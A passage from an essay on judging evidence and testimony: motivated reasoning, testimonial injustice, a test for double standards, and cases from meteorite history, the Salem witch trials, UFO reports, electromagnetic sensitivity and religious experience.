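People treat arguments in much the same way. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and search harder for ways to refute them. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge) found that people uncritically accept arguments for their own side.

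Scientists also judge methods more harshly when they dislike the results. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 referees a paper on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it. All of them had reviewed for a journal that promoted the use of rewards, so they probably preferred results in favor of rewards. Every copy described the same methods, but Mahoney switched the labels on the results so that some referees read that rewards worked and others that they backfired. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results favored rewards and 2.4 when they did not.

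Mahoney had also overlooked a misprint in the paper, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees given unwelcome results noticed the problem, compared with three of the 12 given welcome ones. These are small groups, but the detail is revealing because the mistake was real. The referees who caught it were doing their job properly, and the bias lay in how casually referees read the paper when they liked its results.

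*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes a similar experiment that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about a third replied. Each respondent judged an invented telepathy experiment that was either well or badly designed and either did or did not find telepathy. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with. The effect was slightly larger among sceptics, but that difference could have been due to chance.

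These effects are usually moderate. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on political bias and found an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Roughly, if two people with the same politics read the same study, but with the results reversed for one of them, the person whose side the results support will rate it higher about 64 per cent of the time. Without bias, the figure would be 50 per cent.

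Recent work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that the basic effect has held up in many settings. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment with American adults, found that people rated experts more favourably when the experts agreed with them, especially on questions they saw as moral. This agreement did not change how they felt about scientists in general.

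### When it is right to check a surprising result harder

Someone who already thought a result unlikely may have good reason to judge it more strictly. If a kitchen thermometer reads 60 degrees Celsius, a sensible person suspects the thermometer. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* similarly argues that plausibility should play an important part in judging research. Koehler's sceptics could give the same reason for being stricter about telepathy results.

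Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty does not deter murder. She also knows that one study in five on such questions has a hidden flaw that makes its result no better than a coin toss, while sound studies are right 95 per cent of the time. If a new study finds that the death penalty deters murder, the chance that it is flawed rises from 20 to 47 per cent. If it finds no deterrence, the chance falls to 13 per cent. She should therefore check a study that finds deterrence before one that finds none. A colleague who is 90 per cent sure of the opposite should check them in the reverse order, and neither researcher is necessarily biased.

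But the surprising study should still change her mind. Before she checks it for flaws, it should raise her probability that the death penalty deters murder from 10 to 41 per cent, which already allows for a possible flaw. If she checks and can rule out a flaw, her probability should rise to 68 per cent. She would be using the same prior twice if she decided that the study was 47 per cent likely to be flawed because its result is surprising, and then discounted the result on that basis. That mistake would leave her at only 24 per cent.

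So stubbornness is poor evidence of bias. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* points out that people may give unwelcome evidence its full weight and still not change their minds, because what they knew before outweighs it. They may also give it too little weight. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists about findings that other researchers had tried to reproduce. The psychologists adjusted their beliefs in the direction of the new evidence, but by less than Bayes' theorem required.

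The best way to separate prior odds from bias is to ask people for a judgment before they know the result. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four experiments in which 4,010 people rated the methods of a politically relevant study either before or after learning its results. Those who knew the results let their politics affect their ratings more than people with similar views who did not know them, mainly by marking down the studies they disliked.

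The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost have argued that even this can be rational, because someone who is confident of the truth can infer that a study with the wrong answer was a bad study. The calculation about the death penalty supports them when the flaw is hidden, but not when readers are judging something they can see on the page. A sample of 200 people is the same size whatever the results, and Celniker asked about specific features of this sort. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024), an article on the same experiments, reports that what people wanted to be true affected their ratings separately from what they already believed, so prior odds could not justify that part of the effect.

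Whether a difference in standards is justified also depends on where the prior came from. Hutmacher and colleagues note that strict checking of unwelcome evidence makes sense if a person's views mostly rest on good evidence. But people choose whom to trust, and if they chose badly, the same habit makes their earlier mistakes harder to correct. An astronomer who doubts claims of alien visitors after investigating a hundred sightings has better grounds for doubt than one who has only heard colleagues laugh about them.

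### Prejudice about the speaker

In the experiments so far, people favoured a conclusion, but they may also be unfair to the person reporting it. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wants listeners to monitor speakers) introduced the term testimonial injustice in 2007. It means giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is.

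Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* who is on trial in 1930s Alabama for a rape he did not commit. The evidence suggests that a left-handed man beat the woman accusing Robinson, whose left arm is useless, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to take his word over hers. In effect, they give his denial a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignore the evidence that should have led them to believe him.

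Fricker considers it unjust to doubt someone because of a low opinion of their group that persists in spite of the evidence. California's old warning about rape complainants put an opinion of this kind into a jury instruction. Other doubts can be innocent, even when they are mistaken. A listener who has always heard that liars avoid eye contact may reasonably doubt an honest man who avoids hers. She has misread him without being prejudiced against him. It is also not unjust to doubt someone who has lied about the same subject before.

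Fricker was mainly concerned with people who get too little credibility. Jennifer Lackey has since argued that people can also suffer from getting too much, using false confessions as her example. Police may question a suspect for many hours, lie to him about the evidence and suggest that he can go home if he admits the crime. Police and jurors then believe his confession but not his retraction the next day, which in Lackey's view means they believe him only when he is least free to say what he thinks.

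It is sensible to believe confessions because people rarely lie to get themselves into prison. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of guilty suspects confess under ordinary questioning, but only one innocent suspect in 200 does. A guilty suspect is then 100 times as likely to confess as an innocent one, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. If harsher methods get confessions from 60 per cent of guilty suspects and 10 per cent of innocent ones, the ratio drops to 6. Jurors who do not know how the police obtained a confession cannot tell which ratio applies.

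Some jurors believe a confession despite very strong evidence against it. Juan Rivera confessed to murdering an 11-year-old girl in Illinois in 1992, after several days of questioning. In 2005 a DNA test showed that semen from her body was not his. A jury convicted him again in 2009, and he remained in prison until an appeal court overturned the verdict in 2011. In 2004 the legal scholars Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions and found that about four in five of the defendants who went to trial were convicted. Known cases are not a representative sample, but it is clearly hard to persuade a jury that a confession was false.

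It is harder to measure how much credibility people lose because of who they are, since outside a laboratory different speakers usually say different things. In 2010 the psychologists Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar had people listen to trivia, such as a claim that giraffes can go without water for longer than camels. Listeners thought the statements slightly less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent, by roughly a twentieth of the scale, even though they knew the speakers were reading out what the researchers had given them. Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed this to the effort of understanding an accent, in which case the loss of credibility would be unfair but not caused by prejudice. Later experiments have not always found the effect. A small average effect also doesn't show how much credibility people lose in the worst cases, such as a Black witness testifying before an all-white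 jury in the 1930s.

### The swap test

Both kinds of unfairness can be looked for in the same way. Keep the evidence fixed, change the conclusion or the speaker, and ask whether the demand for evidence would change. If it would, name the difference that explains it. There are four good candidates:

- The prior odds of the claim are lower.
- Reports of this kind, or from this witness, are wrong more often.
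- Acting on a false report would do more harm.
- Better evidence is available at a reasonable cost.

If none of them applies, the stricter demand is a double standard.

People seem to judge evidence more fairly when they ask whether they would have judged it the same way if it had supported the other side. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and a colleague repeated the death penalty experiment with two sets of instructions. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference, but telling them to ask this question at each step of judging a study largely removed the bias.

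The test can fail because people are good at inventing reasons. Celniker mentions research on hiring in which evaluators decided that experience mattered most when their favourite candidate had experience, and that education mattered most when he had education instead. Each reason sounds fine alone, like the official's complaints about the minimum wage. It is therefore safer to write down what evidence would be enough before hearing the report, and to prefer reasons that somebody can check, such as a record of how often similar reports were wrong.

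Suppose a pilot sees a light near a runway and reports a drone, and the airport takes the pilot's word for it. The next day the same pilot sees a similar light in similar conditions but reports a craft from another planet, and the airport asks for radar data and a second witness. Now suppose the porter who saw Gray take the company car reports it to the company. A manager's word alone can get someone dismissed there, but the company tells the porter that it needs another witness.

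| Possible reason for the stricter demand | Pilot reports an alien craft instead of a drone | Porter reports Gray instead of a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prior odds | Yes, much lower | No, the claim is the same |
| More frequent mistakes | Yes, many known mistakes and no confirmed cases | Only if the company can show it |
| More harm from a false report | Depends on what the airport does next | No, Gray loses his job either way |
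| Better evidence available | Yes, in both versions | Yes, in both versions |

The airport's stricter standard is justified only for the part of the report that changed. An alien craft has lower prior odds than a drone, so the airport can reasonably ask for much more evidence before believing in one, but not before believing that *something* was near the runway. If it sent a car to look for the drone but threw away the second report unread, it would be applying the stricter standard to a claim it had accepted the day before.

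The company probably fails. A manager at the same window, under the same lamp, would have been just as likely to mistake the driver. The company could point out that the porter once quarrelled with Gray, which would be a fair reason if it also discounted managers who had quarrelled with Gray. Records showing that porters' reports are wrong more often than managers' would also be a fair reason. But if the company only has a feeling that managers are more reliable, it is treating the porter unjustly.

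The company still has to decide which standard to keep. In the original case, one witness's testimony made it only 69 per cent probable that Gray took the car. That is weak grounds for dismissing anyone, so the company would do better to ask for a second source for managers' accusations as well.

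## Testimony about things that are hard to test

A company that doubts the porter can check the gate log or look for someone else who was awake. Other witnesses describe things that are much harder to check, such as a past event that can't be repeated or an experience that only the witness can have.

An unrepeatable event is hard to test only if it leaves little evidence or if nobody can interpret the evidence it leaves. A theft can't be repeated, but police can solve one when the stolen car turns up in somebody's garage. Private experiences are hard to test because nobody else can feel a patient's headache. In both cases, testimony may still justify an investigation or rule out some explanations, and it occasionally settles the question.

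### Stones from the sky

Most scholars in the later 18th century did not believe that stones fall from the sky. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, explains that Aristotle and Newton had both taught that there are no small bodies in space beyond the Moon, so falling stones seemed to have nowhere to come from. Naturalists had also examined the "thunder-stones" that people believed had fallen in storms and identified them as fossils, lumps of minerals and prehistoric tools. In one 16th-century story from Saxony, a thunder-stone split an oak, and farmers dug it out. Lightning may well have hit the tree, but the stone had probably been in the ground for thousands of years.

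In 1790 Andreas Stütz, a museum official in Vienna, rejected testimony that would have impressed a court. Seven witnesses from widely separated places in Croatia had sworn in 1751 to a huge explosion and a ball of fire, and some had seen a mass of iron hit a ploughed field. Stütz published their statements and noted that they told the story artlessly and had no reason to agree on a falsehood. But he thought it would be "unpardonable" for a modern reader to believe that the iron had fallen from heaven, and he suggested that lightning had turned iron ore into metal.

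In the same year, a fireball exploded over Barbotan in southern France. Jean Saint-Amans, who thought the stories of falling stones absurd, demanded an official statement. To his surprise, he received one, in which a mayor and his deputy stated that at least 300 citizens had seen the stones fall. The editor of a scientific journal lamented that a whole municipality had tried to certify "a physically impossible phenomenon". He treated the prior odds as zero, so no number of witnesses could have persuaded him.

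The physicist Ernst Chladni, who also had a doctorate in law, was more willing to believe witnesses. In 1793 he spent three weeks in a library in Göttingen collecting reports of 24 fireballs and 18 falls of stone or iron. The descriptions were so alike from century to century that he concluded the witnesses were telling the truth. Critics complained that he had built a theory on folk tales, and they had a point, because stories about thunder-stones had also stayed similar over the centuries.

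Chemical analysis eventually ended the deadlock. In 1769 three French chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, analysed a stone that harvesters said they had seen fall, and decided that lightning had struck ordinary sandstone. When a stone from another province proved very similar, they inferred only that lightning tends to strike that kind of rock. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon showed that four supposedly fallen stones from different countries were much alike and differed from known rocks of the Earth's crust. The metal grains in them contained nickel, as did the large masses of iron that some people said had fallen. Saint-Amans read about this, remembered that a stone had come with the statement from Barbotan, and ran to his cabinet, where he found that it matched the description.

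De Bournon argued that chance could not explain why the same unusual type of stone kept turning up where people, whatever their social rank, had seen one fall. Suppose one stone in 1,000 on the ground were of this type. If four mistaken witnesses each picked up a stone at random, the chance that all four stones would be of this type is one in a trillion. Sceptical editors had objected that people who search for a strange black stone after a fireball will always find one. That objection makes a black surface much weaker evidence, but it doesn't apply to nickel, which the searchers could not have been looking for.

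In *Control of the Data*, part of a 1978 study of the meteorite controversy, Ron Westrum argues that the scholars' real difficulty was that they could not check what the witnesses saw. Once they could test the stones, they no longer had to take a peasant's word. Westrum also suspects that they disliked the idea of peasants and clergymen instructing them.

### Biot's inquiry at L'Aigle

On 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell around the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent a young physicist, Jean-Baptiste Biot, to investigate. He took a stone from Barbotan with him and approached the town by an indirect route, asking people along the way what they had heard and from which direction.

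Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn’t Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* quotes the researcher Matthieu Gounelle on the two kinds of evidence that Biot brought back. The stones resembled the one from Barbotan but nothing from the district's mines, foundries and factories. The witnesses came from different walks of life, and Biot thought it ridiculous to suppose that they had conspired to describe something that never happened. He also mapped the stones, which covered an ellipse about 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, stretched along the path of the fireball. Villagers who each knew only their own fields could hardly have invented that pattern.

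The magazine's title exaggerates a little, because Howard's chemistry had persuaded several leading scientists the year before. L'Aigle convinced the remaining doubters that stones fall, but it did not settle where they come from, which no villager could have seen. Some scientists thought the stones formed in the atmosphere, and others thought volcanoes on the Moon threw them out. According to Marvin, conclusive evidence that the stones come from within the solar system arrived only in the 1950s, when scientists worked out their orbits.

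People who defend unpopular claims are fond of this story because experts dismissed honest witnesses and turned out to be wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often experts make that mistake. The same scholars also dismissed reports of rains of blood, milk, wool and flesh, and nobody celebrates the witnesses to those. Suppose experts dismiss 100 kinds of strange report and five prove true. Someone who hears only about those five will think that experts are usually wrong, although they were right 95 times.

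The story is more useful as a warning about ridicule. In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, Westrum says that the scholars reasonably assumed they would have heard about falling stones if there were any. But witnesses who expect ridicule keep quiet, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. *The Effect of Ridicule* gives the example of Tata, an Italian scholar who could hardly keep from laughing when a prince told him that a stone had fallen in Calabria. The prince sent him the stone and a sworn account from the witnesses. Tata was impressed, but he did not publish the evidence for 39 years.

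### Spectres at Salem

Courts have also made the opposite mistake and trusted testimony that nobody could check. In 1692 witnesses in Salem, Massachusetts, testified that spectres of their neighbours had pinched, bitten and choked them. People believed that a witch could send out a spectre while her body was somewhere else. According to the Library of Congress's *Evidence from Invisible Worlds in Salem* (2020), the authorities indicted more than 150 people, hanged 19 and crushed one to death. The judges justified hearing this testimony by citing a 1662 English witch trial. The judge in that trial was Matthew Hale, whose caution about rape complainants later became California's jury warning.

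An alibi can't refute testimony about a spectre. If the porter says that Gray was in the yard at two in the morning, Gray can call a friend who was with him on the other side of town. Kreutter (2011) quotes Ann Putnam's testimony against Mary Bradbury, who was accused of witchcraft. Putnam said that Bradbury had been tormenting her since Bradbury went to prison, and that either Bradbury "or hir Apperance" had done it. Even proof that Bradbury never left her cell would not have contradicted this testimony.

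The Salem judges thought they could test for witchcraft by watching how the accusers reacted to a suspect. *Two Letters of Gov. William Phips*, by the governor of Massachusetts, describes how the accusers fell to the ground in agony when a suspect looked at them and recovered when the suspect touched them. Everyone in the room could see this, but the accusers could also see who was looking at them or touching them. Hale's court had run a better test thirty years earlier. Several gentlemen covered a girl's eyes with an apron and had somebody else touch her, and she reacted just as she had to the supposed witch. The gentlemen declared the whole affair a fraud, but the jury convicted both defendants. The Salem judges owned a printed report of that trial but did not repeat the test with the apron.

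The ministers who attacked this evidence mostly believed in witches. In *Cases of Conscience*, written in 1692 and excerpted in *Two Learned Opinions on the Witchcraft Trials*, Harvard president Increase Mather argued that the devil could make a bewitched person believe that an innocent neighbour was tormenting her. This argument is an undercutting defeater. The witness may be honest and describe exactly what she saw, but if the devil can imitate anybody, she would see the same shape whether her neighbour was guilty or innocent, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.

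Mather would have convicted only on a free confession, or on the oaths of two credible people who had seen the accused do something that only a witch could do. Callis (2005), in *The Aftermath of the Salem Witch Trials*, finds almost the same rule in an anonymous dialogue by the Boston minister Samuel Willard. The rule would have saved many of the accused, but it could not have made the trials sound, because two neighbours who are wrong about what witches can do may honestly support each other's testimony.

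Mather's son Cotton seems to have thought that testimony about a spectre was enough to charge someone but not enough to convict. That would be a sensible use of weak evidence if an investigation could then turn up something better. But at Salem the accused waited for trial in freezing jails, and a charge alone could ruin them.

Phips stopped the court in October 1692, after accusers had named people he was sure were innocent. By then they had also named his wife. Some of the judges admitted that their earlier proceedings were "not grounded upon a right foundation". A new court sat in January 1693 and gave much less weight to testimony about spectres. It cleared 49 of the 52 people it tried, and Phips reprieved the other three.

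The change suggests that spectral evidence had mattered a great deal, although public opinion had also turned against the trials by then. But the historian Wendel Craker found, in *Spectral Evidence, Non-Spectral Acts of Witchcraft, and Confession at Salem in 1692* (1997), that the first court never tried anyone whose only alleged offence was appearing as a spectre. The judges also told Phips that they had ordinary human testimony against everyone they condemned. Spectral evidence may have mattered because it made flimsy evidence about curses and quarrels look convincing.

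### A car crash and a flying saucer

Critics who say that courts would believe a UFO witness have no precedent to cite. In February 2023 Bohlander searched legal databases in several countries for cases that mentioned UFOs or aliens. Apart from mental health proceedings and requests for government documents, he found 64 American cases from 1977 to 2022. The court did not have to decide in any of them whether an encounter had taken place. Most were criminal cases, and many raised the question of the defendant's sanity.

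In a German case from 1983, a man had persuaded a young woman that he came from Sirius and that if she killed herself, she would come back to life in a different body near Geneva. She survived, and the courts found him guilty of attempted murder. To reach that verdict, they had to decide what she believed, but not whether he came from Sirius.

There were no real cases, so Bohlander invented one in which a driver blames a UFO for a crash. The driver swerves into the opposite lane in broad daylight and badly injures a woman in an oncoming car. He says a large disc with flashing lights flew low over him and the shock made him lose control. She sues him in a German court, and Bohlander assumes that the driver has to prove there was a UFO.

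In one version, the two drivers were alone and the woman disputes the man's story. Bohlander expects the judge to say that she is not fully convinced, so the man loses. The judge does not have to find that he lied or that UFOs do not exist.

In another version, two people in the car behind say they saw the disc too, and a wildlife photographer nearby took a series of pictures of it. None of them knows either driver. The judge would have to hear these witnesses and have an expert examine the pictures. If the evidence held up, Bohlander thinks the judge might find that there was a UFO. The ruling would be unprecedented, but it would concern an unidentified object, not necessarily an alien one.

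In the last version there are no other witnesses, but the injured woman agrees that she saw the UFO. She sues because she thinks an experienced driver should have kept control. German civil courts must accept a fact that both sides agree on, unless it is obviously untrue, and Bohlander doubts that a judge could call UFOs obviously untrue today. The judge would therefore have to treat the UFO as real in her judgment, without hearing any evidence about it, and decide whether the driver swerved by reflex, as if stung in the face by a wasp, or reacted carelessly, as if swatting at one.

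This last version is a good reason not to treat a court's findings as discoveries. By agreeing that there was a UFO, two drivers could require the judge to accept it as fact, but an astronomer would learn nothing from the judgment that she could not have learned from the drivers. Only the version with the photographer resembles Biot's inquiry, because it has separate witnesses and something to examine.

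### Official inquiries into unidentified objects

In 2023 a panel of 16 experts appointed by NASA reported that it had found no evidence that UFOs come from beyond the Earth. It said eyewitness reports can be compelling but usually lack the information needed to settle what somebody saw. The panel also examined a famous Navy video that seems to show an object racing over the sea. It used the figures on the screen to calculate that the object was about 13,000 feet up and moving at roughly 40 miles an hour, which the wind could explain. Most of the apparent speed came from the movement of the jet that filmed it.

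Few witnesses can go back and check what they saw, but the former astronaut Scott Kelly told a public meeting about one who did. On a flight off Virginia, the officer in the back seat was convinced that they had passed a UFO. They turned round to look and found a balloon in the shape of Bart Simpson.

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office collects reports from pilots and others, and counted 757 new ones in its 2024 annual report. It explained 292 (39 per cent) as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft. Another 444 (59 per cent) contained too little information to analyse, and 21 (3 per cent) deserved further study. The office's director said he could not explain some of those 21. The 444 reports that lacked information are not evidence for or against alien craft, because a vague report of either a balloon or an alien craft would be among them.

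The same office reviewed US government investigations since 1945 and reported in March 2024 that none had confirmed a visit by aliens. It traced many of the claims about secret programmes to rebuild crashed alien craft to a small group of people who had been repeating them to each other. If that is right, their many statements should count for little more than one. Believers may fairly object that a Pentagon office is not an independent source on what the Pentagon may be hiding. A laboratory test is less open to this objection because others can repeat it. Using a method similar to the one that had vindicated witnesses to falling stones in Howard's work, Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined a piece of metal said to come from a crashed alien craft. It found a magnesium alloy with the isotope proportions expected on Earth, which did not support the people who had vouched for the metal.

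Physical traces support a witness's account only if the evidence for them does not come from the same witness. Bohlander cites Mark Rodeghier's 1981 study of 441 reports of cars that malfunctioned near a UFO. Rodeghier argued that a car is a kind of instrument, which the UFO affects independently of the driver. But if the only evidence that the engine died is the driver's word, the car adds little to the driver's story.

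Since May 2026, the US government has been releasing reports that outsiders can search for patterns and ordinary causes. Publication doesn't make the reports more likely to be true, but it may reduce the ridicule that kept Tata silent. The NASA panel wanted to reduce the stigma for pilots, and *Meteorites and Other Anomalies* draws a similar lesson from the 18th century, that information about strange events has to reach people who can assess it.

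A report can narrow the possibilities even when it cannot show what somebody saw. Suppose an astronomer takes a call about a strange light. Before she hears any details, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it was an aircraft, 30 per cent a planet, 19 per cent a satellite and 1 per cent anything else. The caller then says that the light stayed in one place for an hour. She estimates that people would say this about 60 per cent of planets, 2 per cent of aircraft, 1 per cent of satellites and 20 per cent of other things. She then checks her charts and finds that no bright planet was in the sky.

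| Explanation | Before any details | After "it hung there for an hour" | After ruling out planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50% | 5% | 72% |
| Planet | 30% | 93% | 0% |
| Satellite | 19% | 1% | 14% |
| Anything else | 1% | 1% | 14% |

She learned from the caller's testimony what to check. "Anything else" is now about 14 times as likely as when she picked up the phone, which may be enough to justify asking the local airport about helicopters. The 14 per cent for "anything else" also covers balloons and hoaxes, so an alien craft is much less likely than that, whatever one thinks of Hanson's prior.

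### What someone feels and what caused it

In 1995 the *British Medical Journal* described a builder who jumped onto a 15-centimetre nail. The nail came out through the top of his boot, and he was in so much pain that doctors gave him strong sedatives before pulling it out. When they took off the boot, they found that the nail had passed between his toes without touching his foot.

The builder was almost certainly right that he was in pain, which nobody else was in as good a position to know, but he was wrong that the nail had gone through his foot, as anybody could see once the boot was off. An honest person is rarely mistaken about being in severe pain, so the main reason to doubt such a report is the chance that the speaker is lying or exaggerating. A report about the cause of a pain can also be an honest mistake. The US disability rules on pain draw roughly this distinction.

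Some people say that mobile phones, power lines or Wi-Fi give them headaches, burning skin or exhaustion. Researchers can test the claimed cause by switching a signal on and off without telling anyone. In 2006 James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London tested 60 people who said they were sensitive to mobile phone signals and 60 who did not. Each sat through three sessions, one with no signal. Among those who reported sensitivity, 60 per cent thought a signal was present when a normal phone signal was on, and 63 per cent thought so when there was none. Their reports of feeling a signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so close to 1 that they were practically no evidence of whether the signal was on.

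People who say electromagnetic fields make them ill do suffer, and some have developed severe symptoms during fake exposure in experiments. By 2010 Rubin and colleagues had found 46 blinded experiments with 1,175 people who reported this sensitivity. Together, the experiments gave no reliable evidence that the fields caused the symptoms. Expecting to feel ill may be enough to cause them. In another experiment, people sat near what they believed was a Wi-Fi transmitter, some of them after watching a television report about the dangers of Wi-Fi, and more than half reported symptoms although nothing was switched on.

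People who believe they are sensitive to electromagnetic fields object to laboratory tests because a laboratory is stressful and unlike home. To address this objection, Dutch researchers tested 42 people at home or in another place where they felt comfortable, in a trial published in 2017. They exposed each person to the kind of field that the person said caused a reaction, and none detected it better than chance. Everyone in that trial had said they reacted within minutes. People whose symptoms take days to appear are harder to test, so the experiments count less against their claims.

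A blinded test can also vindicate a witness. Joy Milne, a retired nurse in Scotland, said that she could smell Parkinson's disease. Nobody around her could smell it, but others could still test whether she was right. Researchers in Edinburgh gave her 12 T-shirts, six worn by patients and six by people not known to have the disease. She identified all six patients, but said that one of the others had it too. Eight months later, he told the researchers that he had been diagnosed with Parkinson's. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting all 12 right. Chemists have since found distinctive compounds in patients' skin oil.

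### Swinburne on religious experience

Researchers have no controlled test for a person's claim to have felt the presence of God. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne argued in *The Existence of God* (1979) that such reports are still evidence. By his principle of credulity, if it seems to someone that a thing is present, then it probably is, unless there is a special reason for doubt. (Reid used the same phrase for trust in other people, but Swinburne's principle is about trusting one's own experience.) By his principle of testimony, other people's experiences are probably as they report them, with the same exception. Together the two principles mean that if a woman says she was aware of God, her friends have some reason to think that God was there.

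Swinburne's main argument is that we could know almost nothing without the principle of credulity. Anyone who refused to trust how things seem until she had proved that her senses were reliable would have to use her senses in the proof. He allows four kinds of special reason for doubt:

- The person or the conditions are unreliable, for example because she has taken a hallucinogenic drug.
- People have usually been wrong about such things in similar circumstances.
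- There is strong evidence that the thing was not there.
- Something else probably caused the experience.

Critics think at least one of these reasons nearly always applies. Believers in different religions report experiences of different gods, or of no god, and they cannot all be right. Swinburne can answer that the reports agree on something vaguer, such as a power greater than ourselves, just as the people of L'Aigle could agree that stones had fallen without knowing where they came from. But this agreement has less weight if human brains tend to produce the same impression whether or not there is a God. Believers would then be like the witnesses who all see a black ball as white because of a reflection in the room.

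There is some evidence that changes in the brain can produce religious experiences. In 2006, researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave 36 volunteers psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. They classed 22 of the volunteers as having had a complete mystical experience, compared with only four after a different drug. A believer can reply that this does not rule out a god, just as seeing flashes of light when you press on a closed eye does not rule out lamps. That is correct, but somebody who sees flashes only while pressing on her eye should not conclude that there is a lamp in the room. Most religious experiences do not involve drugs, so the experiment does not settle what causes them.

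The American philosopher Michael Martin used the principle of credulity against belief in God. If things are probably as they seem, he argued, then God is probably absent, because many people have prayed sincerely and felt nothing. Swinburne replies that failing to notice something is evidence of its absence only if a person would have noticed it if it were there. Someone looking round an empty room would see a table if there were one, but nobody knows when God would choose to be noticed.

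This reply has a drawback. William Rowe, another American philosopher, objected that we know what makes people see tables that are not there, such as bad light or too much wine, so we know when to distrust their reports. If nobody knows when a real experience of God should occur, nobody can tell which reports of God to distrust either. Swinburne's default might still hold, but having no known reason for doubt would be much less reassuring than it is with tables.

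William Alston defended religious experience in *Perceiving God* (1991) by arguing that its critics applied a double standard. Nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them, so he thought it unfair to insist that religious experience pass tests suited to physical objects. He is right that a God who acts freely would not appear on demand. But a good explanation for the lack of tests does not supply the evidence they would have provided, just as the Salem court's explanation for why nobody else could see the spectres was not evidence that the spectres existed.

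A person who hears a trusted friend describe a religious experience can reasonably believe that the friend had it. Whether the experience also makes God's existence more likely depends on how often people would have such experiences if there were no God. The friend's account is a strong reason to believe in God if the listener thinks they would be rare, but a listener who expects them to be common can accept the whole account and still look for another cause.
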